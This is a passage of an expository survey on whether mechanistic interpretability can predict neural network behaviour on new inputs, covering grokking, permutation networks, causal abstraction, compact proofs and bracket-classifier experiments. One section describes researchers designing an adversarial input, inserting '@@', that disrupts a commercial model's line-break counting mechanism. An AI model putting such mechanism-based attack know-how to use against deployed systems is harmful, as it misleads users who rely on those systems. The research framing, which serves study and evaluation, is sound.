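Any of these could be false. The network might detect webbed feet but not use them to classify the bird. It might detect feet only when the photograph contains water. Its foot detector might really respond to orange patches, which were always feet in the training photographs but could be fallen leaves on a lawn. Or the grass might raise the score for "land bird" by more than the feet raise the score for "water bird".

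We can write the network's score for "water bird" minus its score for "land bird" as m(x) + r(x), where m(x) is the mechanism's contribution on photograph x and r(x) is the contribution of everything else. If the foot detector contributes 3 on the lawn photograph, the network will answer "water bird" unless the rest of the network contributes −3 or less. On the training photographs r(x) may have stayed between −1 and 1, but none of them showed a duck on grass, so r(x) could fall outside that range on the lawn photograph. Researchers can ablate the foot detector only on photographs they already have, and the effect can be different on new ones.

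Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually work out a transformer's mechanism one input at a time, which guarantees nothing even about nearby inputs. Their method calculates, for example, whether the same few words keep the most attention for every change to an input within a given bound. This helps to establish that the same mechanism operates on slightly altered inputs, but a new setting such as a duck on a lawn is a much larger change.

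### Addition modulo 113

The argument works best for a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task is to take two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

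The network treats each number as a position on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. A lookup table called the embedding gives the cosine and sine of this angle. As a runs from 0 to 112, these values rise and fall k times, so they form waves. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle layers combine the waves for a and b using the standard identities

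cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

For each possible answer c, the output layer then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns, which is a whole number only if 113 divides k(a + b − c). Because 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this happens only if 113 divides a + b − c. The only value of c from 0 to 112 that meets this condition is the correct remainder.

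If a = 100 and b = 50, their sum is 150, so the correct answer modulo 113 is 37. At frequency 14, each step of 1 moves 14/113 of a turn around the circle. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 44/113 and 50 is at 22/113. Adding them gives 66/113, which is the position of 37. But 45 is at 65/113, so it scores almost as well at this frequency, and a little noise could make it score higher. The other frequencies separate 37 from 45. The table assumes that all five frequencies count equally, although their strengths differ somewhat in the real network.

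| Frequency | c = 37 | c = 38 | c = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

This explains how the network can answer pairs it wasn't trained on. On average, 100 was the first number in about 34 training pairs, and 50 was the second in about 34. Those pairs were enough for training to place both numbers on the circles. The rule for combining positions is the same for every pair, so the network can combine 100 and 50 without having trained on them together.

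The evidence that the network uses this mechanism is strong. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in its output scores, its loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the cosines and sines of those frequencies, its loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The features also keep their meaning across inputs, because the lookup table has the same entry for 100 whatever number comes next.

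The same network shows that one mechanism can override another. It memorised the training pairs in roughly the first 1,400 passes. The waves then developed gradually until about pass 9,400, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered. Accuracy rose only when weight decay removed the memorised part. Someone who correctly identified the waves at pass 9,000 and predicted that the network would answer new pairs correctly would often have been wrong.

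### Where the account stops

The account does not cover inputs other than the 113 symbols. A person would see that 113 leaves the same remainder as 0, but the network has no entry for 113 in its lookup table. An engineer could add one, and the answers would then depend on its contents. If the new entry copied the entry for 0, the network would add correctly. If it were random, the waves would be meaningless, and knowing how the network combines them would not help predict the answer.

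The tests therefore cover only one kind of novelty. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which studies a related task, describes its test set as containing "no new elements, only new combinations of them".

Even for the 113 symbols, the original account left a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the middle layer carries out the multiplications in the identities. A neuron in that layer can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The missing step turned out to resemble numerical integration, in which one approximates an integral by adding up many values. Suppose each neuron receives cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ), with a different shift φ for each neuron. If the next layer multiplies each neuron's output by cos(2φ) and adds up the results, the total approximates

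∫ ReLU[cos(wa − φ) + cos(wb − φ)] cos(2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)),

where φ runs over a full turn. The last factor is the wave that the network needs. But the factor before it depends on a − b, and it can be close to zero. At frequency 14 it is only 0.014 for two numbers that differ by 4, such as 54 and 50. A network of this kind that relied on frequency 14 alone would have trouble with that pair, which nobody could have predicted from the identities. A more complete account of the mechanism thus gives better predictions of where the network is fragile.

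An account of one network may also not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar waves in an image generator that had learned to add.

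### Rival accounts of the same network

Researchers can also disagree about which mechanism a single network uses, as they did for networks that learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and performing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call these 120 permutations a group and the operation of combining them multiplication. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and has to output their product, ab.

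Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network represents each permutation as a matrix. It multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c, and takes the trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal), which is highest when c = ab. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. In the network they analysed most closely, two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When they kept only those patterns, the loss fell by 70%.

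*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) copied the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Almost every neuron sorted permutations into cosets, which are sets such as all the permutations that move object 1 to place 5. The paper found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

One such neuron works roughly as follows. Suppose ab means performing b first and then a. If b moves object 1 to place 3, and a moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then ab moves object 1 to place 5. The neuron gives each of the five places a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number of the place b moves object 1 to, and subtracts the number of the place whose contents a moves to place 5. The result is zero only if the two places match. Any other result counts against answers that move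 object 1 to place 5. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so detecting them requires a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, many such neurons identify the answer by elimination.

The two accounts are easy to confuse because they predict nearly the same scores. An ordinary permutation matrix has a 1 on its diagonal for each object that stays in place, so the trace of the matrix for ab multiplied by the inverse of c counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place. A network that compares places one at a time gets the same count without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues therefore argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account too.

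They also tested definite predictions of their account by changing the network. For example, they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the size of a negative result instead of setting it to zero. This should help if neurons detect mismatches, and the loss did fall. They saw no reason to expect this if the network was multiplying matrices.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors in the network, such as five evenly spaced points that stand for the five objects. This accounts for both the matrix patterns and the cosets. They also made Stander and colleagues' alterations to a network that they knew the coset account could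 not fit, and the results went in the same direction as in the original tests. Passing those tests was therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than it had seemed.

Every account predicts correct answers on the 14,400 pairs of permutations, but the accounts differ in what they predict when someone changes the network. Researchers took several attempts to find a satisfactory account, even with advantages they lack when studying a language model: they had every possible input, a task that mathematicians understand completely, and a network with a single hidden layer.

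### When several explanations pass the same tests

The dispute over permutations may have arisen from missing evidence. But sometimes all the evidence from familiar inputs fits more than one explanation, so the explanation is not identifiable.

A tiny network is enough to show this. It has two inputs, A and B, which are always 0 or 1 in training, and two hidden units:

h₁ = A + B

h₂ = A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative.

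The output is h₁ − 2h₂, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. One arithmetical explanation is that the network adds the inputs and subtracts twice any excess over 1. A logical explanation is that it computes whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) and whether both are 1 (h₂), then subtracts "both" from "at least one". Both explanations give the right value at every step for all four possible inputs.

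Causal abstraction is a formal way of testing such explanations. Atticus Geiger and others have developed it, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. An explanation is treated as a simple causal model H whose variables correspond to parts of the network N. H is an abstraction of N if making a change in the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the corresponding change in H. In symbols,

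τ(N_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Here τ translates from the network to the simple model, x is an input and i is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the network's activations. The equation has to hold for every x and i in a stated set, but it may fail for inputs outside that set.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. For instance, we can run the tiny network on A = B = 1 and copy the value of "both", which is 1, into a run on A = 1 and B = 0, leaving "at least one" at 1. The output changes from 1 to 0, as the logical explanation predicts. Both explanations pass every such test on the four inputs, because each gives an exact formula for the output in terms of its own variables.

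If A = 2 and B = 0, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 0. The arithmetical explanation predicts this, but the logical one predicts 1, since only one input is on. The unit that stood for "both" is active even though B is 0, so it no longer means "both". No experiment on the original four inputs could have revealed this. The explanation was underspecified in the same way as the curves f and g.

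*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this problem for mechanistic interpretability in general, arguing that several explanations can fit one network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, still lists as an open question whether several mechanistic descriptions of the same behaviour can all be valid. For the tiny network, one can reasonably accept both descriptions on the four original inputs, but anyone who wants to predict the output for A = 2 has to choose between them.

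### Turning a mechanism into a proof

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sequences would prove how accurate it is. A compact proof uses an understanding of the mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy with far less calculation.

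The network first gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, so 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48. It then copies whatever it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network does no worse on a sequence that mixes several smaller numbers than on the worst sequence that repeats just one of them. A proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs use more of this mechanism, for example by treating the attention given to a number as depending only on its size.

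The proof assumes the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. For the bird classifier, it counts an input as correctly classified only if m(x) is greater than the most that r(x) could subtract. This replaces the premise that no other mechanism overrides the known one with an inequality that a computer can check. The table gives averages for three kinds of proof.

| Kind of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations needed |
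|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a way to score any explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

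Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations. Under their explanation, an idealised network treats all 14,400 pairs alike, so running it on one pair gives its lead on every pair. The proof then bounds how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, although all 100 had the matrix patterns and cosets that the earlier teams had reported.

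The coset explanation alone gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. This doesn't show that the explanation is false, since Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic when they converted it into a proof. A good guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it.

A compact proof uses the network's weights, whereas a generalisation bound relies on a sample from the training distribution. The proof can cover any precisely defined set of inputs, in principle even inputs unlike anything in training. But the guarantee is still an average over that set. In Gross and colleagues' networks, the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. All four numbers are below 7 in only about one sequence in 7,000, so this barely affects the average. Someone who used the network only for such small numbers would need a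 separate proof.

### Why the proofs are hard to scale

The main obstacle is that a proof must assume small unexplained errors could add up. Gross and colleagues replaced three of the network's matrices with simpler versions, each close to the original. The actual combined error was small, but the error from the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up, and that the errors simply happen to be unrelated.

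The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose that an explanation describes each block of a network with an error of at most ε, and that each block can magnify a difference in its input by a factor of at most L. The error from an early block passes through all the later ones, so after n blocks the total can be as large as

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

With 24 blocks and ε = 0.01, this is 0.24 if L = 1 but about 168,000 if L = 2. *BlockCert* (2025) derives a limit of this kind for real transformers, but it has to assume the limits on magnification it needs, because it cannot prove them for all possible inputs. It combines these assumed limits with errors measured on sample inputs, and explicitly does not claim a guarantee for every input to a real language model.

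People have also had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper tries to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a tool like a sparse autoencoder that can learn features shared by several layers. Such a proof would depend on how much of the model's computation the features capture, and sparse autoencoders have often missed important parts.

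Even a perfect method would need a precise statement of what to prove. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula for what counts as a harmful answer, or for the set of requests people will make next year.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded Gross and colleagues' project, is trying to relax the requirement for proof by using heuristic explanations. These assume that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate instead of a guarantee, and the estimate may have to be revised if someone notices a connection between the quantities.

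Suppose the known mechanism gives the correct answer a lead of 0.5, and 100 unexplained parts of the network each add or subtract 0.01. In the worst case they subtract 1 in total, so a proof that has to cover the worst case fails. If each part is equally likely to add or subtract, independently of the others, their total is typically only about 0.1 in either direction, and the chance that they cancel the lead is about 3 in 10 million. Estimating the likely total in this way is much closer to how people usually reason about a complicated machine.

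The weak point is the assumption of independence. A new kind of input might make 80 of the parts subtract and only 20 add, for a net change of -0.6, which would reverse the answer. Researchers who had justified the assumption on familiar inputs would have to justify it again for the new ones.

ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports progress on a simpler problem, estimating a network's average output. ARC's method works from the weights and uses no samples, whereas the obvious method is to average the network's outputs on many random inputs. In 2022, Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced a related technique that tracks summary statistics, such as the mean and variance, through a calculation step by step. For instance, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation s, we can calculate without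 running the neuron that its average output after ReLU is about 0.4s.

For wide networks with random weights, ARC found its method substantially more efficient than sampling. The advantage could matter most for rare events. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, a tester needs about 100 million random inputs to see it 100 times, whereas an estimate from the weights doesn't require seeing it. Eric Neyman and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that some method based on a network's structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating such quantities.

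However, ARC's result concerns networks before training. The assumption of independence is most plausible for random weights, because training has not yet created connections between them. To apply the method to a trained network, researchers would have to find the connections that matter, a problem that took several teams to solve for networks that combine permutations. The estimate is also an average over a stated distribution of inputs, so a developer must describe the inputs expected in a new setting before using the estimate there.

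## Experiments that predict new behaviour from a network's internals

A simpler way to test an interpretation is to study a network on familiar inputs, predict what it will do on new ones, and then check. Li and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers rarely do this, and more often predict the effects of altering a network's activations. Li's team tried the simpler test on two groups of small transformers, the first of which classified strings of brackets.

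### Two rules for brackets

Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

| String | Opening | Closing | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()()) | 3 | 3 | valid | valid |
| ))((())) | 3 | 5 | invalid | invalid |
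|)(() | 3 | 3 | valid | invalid |
| ))((()))(( | 5 | 5 | valid | invalid |

Every training string was like one of the first two, satisfying both rules or neither, so a network could classify all of them correctly using either rule. Each new string was like one of the last two and satisfied only one rule, so a network's classifications of these strings showed which rule it had learned.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers on strings of up to 40 brackets. The networks had one to three layers and at most about 150,000 weights, and they varied in number of attention heads, weight decay, random starting weights and training data order. All classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then measured the share of 1,000 new strings that each network rejected, which would be 0% for a perfect counter and 100% for a perfect nesting-checker.

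Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, 28 rejected at least 90%, and only three rejected them all. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could shift a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

Which rule a network learned depended heavily on its depth. None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks were more likely to learn it than three-layer ones. Weight decay made one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to count, but made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting. It's therefore hard to say that either rule is simpler for transformers in general. A theory that predicted the choice from simplicity would need a measure of simplicity that changed with depth.

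### A shortcut that appeared only on new strings

Eighteen one-layer networks followed a third rule on the new strings, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. This rule would be right only 75% of the time on familiar strings, because it accepts all the valid ones and half of the invalid ones. The networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so they must have used a more accurate method for those.

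Li and colleagues think the shortcut was left over from early training. Copies saved during training suggest that other one-layer networks used it on new strings for a while before they switched to counting. No network trained with weight decay had the shortcut at the end of training, which would make sense if weight decay removes mechanisms that a network no longer needs.

On new strings, the shortcut therefore overrode the better mechanism, although it had no detectable effect on familiar ones.

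### Attention patterns and the rule a network follows

These networks produced their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined how much weight each attention head gave from that marker to the other positions.

They looked for heads that responded to violations, positions where the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones. In `)(()`, only the first bracket is a violation. A network that checks nesting has to distinguish strings with violations from strings without them, whereas a network that only counts brackets does not.

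A head counted as hierarchical if it completely separated violations from the other brackets, giving them either more attention or less, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. Nearly all such heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave violations more attention. Sign-matching heads did so only if the last bracket was a violation, and otherwise gave the other brackets more attention. In )(((, only the first bracket is a violation, so a violation-detecting head would give more attention to that bracket and a sign-matching head would give more to the other three.

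These heads were a good sign that a network would check nesting. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. Not having such a head was less informative, because about a third of the networks that rejected most new strings didn't have one. Wen and colleagues had shown in earlier theoretical work that a transformer can check nesting even if it spreads its attention evenly.

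### Are the training settings enough?

Depth and weight decay affected the rule so strongly that someone might have predicted it without looking inside the networks. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on held-out networks. The first was the presence of a hierarchical head. The second used general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share on the end of the string. The third used only depth, the number of heads per layer and weight decay.

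They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one test, the held-back networks had the same settings as the networks used to fit the predictors. In the other, the researchers held back every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

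| Predictor | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In familiar settings, the predictor that took the least compute was the best, and there was no need to examine the networks' internals. That predictor did little better than guessing in unfamiliar settings, while the attention patterns kept much of their predictive value. A developer who changes the training recipe is working in an unfamiliar setting.

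The attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads, although they were not based on the idea of a violation. This is evidence that a network's internals contain information about its future behaviour, but not that a researcher must understand the internals to use that information. However, fitting the statistics required knowing how 150 other networks had treated the new strings.

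An even easier test would have been to run the networks on a string like `)(()` and check their answers. That requires someone to think of such a string, but looking for hierarchical heads requires the same insight, because the researcher has to think of the nesting rule before looking for signs of it.

### Heads that predict a rule without producing it

To test whether the attention patterns caused the behaviour, Li and colleagues ablated them by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. If the patterns carried out the nesting rule, the networks should then have accepted more of the new strings.

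This happened in networks whose heads detected violations on the new strings. But networks whose heads were sign-matching on the new strings rejected more of those strings after the ablation. These heads were just as strongly associated with the nesting rule, yet they interfered with it. Ablating one head at a time produced the same pattern, with smaller effects.

A head's type could also change between familiar and new strings. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket is never a violation, and a sign-matching head should favour brackets that aren't violations. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new ones.

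This makes the result about suppression less paradoxical. The researchers identified the harmful heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting behaviour. The heads a forecaster could have used were therefore, on the whole, helping to produce the predicted behaviour, even if some did not.

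Ablation on familiar strings did not predict any of this well. It lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks had backup mechanisms that worked on familiar strings but became unreliable on new ones.

A network could plausibly fall back on counting brackets if it can't check nesting. If each opening bracket contributes 1 and each closing bracket −1, the average over the whole string is zero exactly when there are equal numbers of each. An attention head can compute this average by attending equally to every position. Counting is enough to classify every familiar string, so a network could lose its ability to check nesting without making more mistakes on those strings.

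### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger transformers, with about 19 million weights each, trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and in training these were always the same word.

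Two rules for turning a statement into a question give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences, but on new sentences some followed the first rule and others the second.

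This time the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that gave the main auxiliary more than 20% of its attention just before the question began, on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% favoured the main auxiliary in new sentences. Of all the networks that favoured the main auxiliary in new sentences, 85% had such a head.

These figures make the head look more predictive than it is. They imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favoured the main auxiliary, so predicting this for every network would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head. A ranking test on held-out networks was more encouraging, with an AUROC of 0.76 for the head. The networks all had the same architecture and training settings, so these could not have helped to tell them apart.

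Ablating these heads changed almost nothing on either familiar or new sentences, so they may be only a by-product of learning the rule.

### Judging a language model's answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a much larger model, the eight-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, would answer an unusual prompt correctly.

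They used five tasks for which other researchers had already described at least part of the mechanism:

- naming the one of two characters that a sentence doesn't mention twice;
- deciding whether a price lies within a given range;
- naming the country a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge;
- obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter.

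The researchers created new settings by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing dollars with another currency or American names with those of Chinese poets. They had no access to the model's training data, so they counted a setting as new if it differed from the prompts used to study the mechanism. In one case, rewording the task about names lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

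Their main method, counterfactual simulation, uses the interchange interventions described earlier. In the task about names, the model stores whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the new prompt mentions Mary and John and says that John gave something away, so the answer is Mary, the first name. The researchers copy the stored position from this prompt into a run on a familiar prompt with the names Alice and Bob, where the answer would normally be Bob. If the model computed the position properly for the new prompt, its output on the familiar prompt should change to Alice. They repeat this with many familiar prompts. The more often the output changes as expected, the more likely they consider the model's answer to the new prompt to be correct.

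The second method, value probing, takes less compute but was usually less accurate. It trains a probe to read the stored value ("first" or "second") and uses the probe's certainty as the score. An activation that lies between the two values suggests that the model has not clearly stored either one.

Huang and colleagues compared both with two simpler approaches. One used the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. The other trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC here is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. The table gives one change for each task, and its confidence column shows the result from the best of four confidence measures.

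| Task and change | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities: different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: a distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, and the ordinary probe was better at judging answers about prices and Harry Potter.

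The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence also depended on the size of the shift. In the task about cities, the researchers varied the country of the two example cities that began the prompt. With Vietnamese cities, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted equally well (both 0.93). With cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best score for confidence fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

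Another weakness of confidence is that someone has to decide in advance how to measure it. For longer Harry Potter passages, the probability of the words that gave the answer predicted correctness very well (0.93), but the probability of the first few words did not (0.63). For reworded questions, the probability of the first few words was informative (0.74), but that of the answer words was useless (0.49).

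This is good evidence that a known mechanism can reveal when a language model is making a mistake, and that it can do so better than the model's confidence when the prompts change substantially. But the largest gains came on tasks where the method was least needed, because a few lines of code can find the unrepeated name or check whether a price is in a range. On the multiple-choice questions, where checking an answer is hard and researchers know only part of the mechanism, the gain was small. For reworded questions about Harry Potter, the gain was smaller than the variation between repetitions of the experiment.

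Counterfactual simulation also has to run the model again for every familiar prompt it uses. More importantly, it needs the model's activations on the new prompt, so it can warn a user about a particular answer but can't tell a developer beforehand which kinds of prompt will cause trouble. It checks the assumption, in the argument from mechanism to behaviour, that the familiar mechanism still operates on a new input.

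### Using a mechanism to mislead a model

A researcher who understands a mechanism should also be able to design an input that makes it fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, determines where to start a new line in fixed-width text.

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it can't see when a line is nearly full as a person can. It has to work out how many characters each token contains, add them up and compare the total with the width of earlier lines. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 55, a seven-letter word won't fit, so the model should start a new line.

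Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in its activations, with nearby counts close together. Attention heads rotate this curve relative to the one for the line width, which gives an estimate of the space left. The model arranges this estimate and the length of the next word so that a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. The researchers checked this account by intervening on the activations.

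They also found what they call "visual illusions", sequences of characters that hijack the counting mechanism. Inserting @@ into a prompt disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. According to Li and colleagues, the idea came from inspecting attention patterns, so it was a prediction about a new input and not just a description of a known mistake.

Confidence can only be measured once someone has an input to try, so it could not have suggested this one. An easier method would be to insert many random sequences and see which ones disrupted the line breaks, which might work almost as well for a behaviour this narrow and quick to check. Knowing the mechanism would help more if the failures were too rare to find by chance, or if each test took a lot of effort.

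An illusion of this kind shows that the mechanism can fail on at least one type of input. It doesn't show how often the model will break lines wrongly in ordinary use, or whether other types of input also make the mechanism fail.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that developers could use interpretability alongside benchmarks to assess models. They want it to help fix known problems, detect faulty reasoning behind answers that look right, and anticipate failures that no test has yet revealed. They say interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve these purposes.

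One of their examples is a translation model that has to choose a gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose that all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then be responding to doctors or to men, and only a response to doctors would mean that the model infers gender from profession. The training data can't distinguish these two explanations, but testing the neuron on a sentence about a woman who is a doctor could.

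Someone has to suspect the bias before they can write that sentence. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers could find possible biases by looking inside the model for features whose directions overlap. Suppose the directions for "doctor" and "male" each have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. An activation of 5 along the "doctor" direction then also registers as 3 along the "male" direction. A researcher who noticed this could write test sentences in which only one of the two concepts applies.

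This is a more modest goal than predicting what the model will do, but it addresses a weakness in the bracket experiments, where the researchers had to think of the informative strings themselves. So far it is only a proposal. Lee and colleagues describe the search for overlapping features as a hypothetical scenario, and they accept that researchers would have to commit to a particular geometric measure before testing its predictions.

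They also rate four families of methods against their three standards and find that none clearly meets all three. Concept bottleneck models, one of the four families, first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answer on them.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
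| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

These ratings are judgements, and the one for attention looks too harsh. Li and colleagues made a falsifiable claim about attention patterns, and the patterns did predict behaviour on new inputs, including in networks trained with unfamiliar settings. It might be fairer to conclude that an attention pattern proves little on its own, but that researchers can show it is predictive by checking it across many networks.

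### Larger models and the AIMO challenge

The work on Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that researchers can use the internals of a real language model to judge individual answers and to construct an input that misleads it. Neither experiment used familiar inputs alone to predict how a model would treat a whole class of new ones. The evidence that such predictions are possible comes from networks with at most 19 million weights, on tasks where researchers had already identified the two competing rules.

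Li and colleagues expect predicting new behaviour from a network's internals to be harder in larger models, where a single attention head has a less distinct role and nobody knows the possible rules in advance. Their method also requires many comparable networks. A developer can train hundreds of tiny transformers, but usually has only a few large models.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tries to test this kind of prediction on models that people use. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve difficult mathematical problems. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem. They have to predict whether the model will still get most of the altered versions right.

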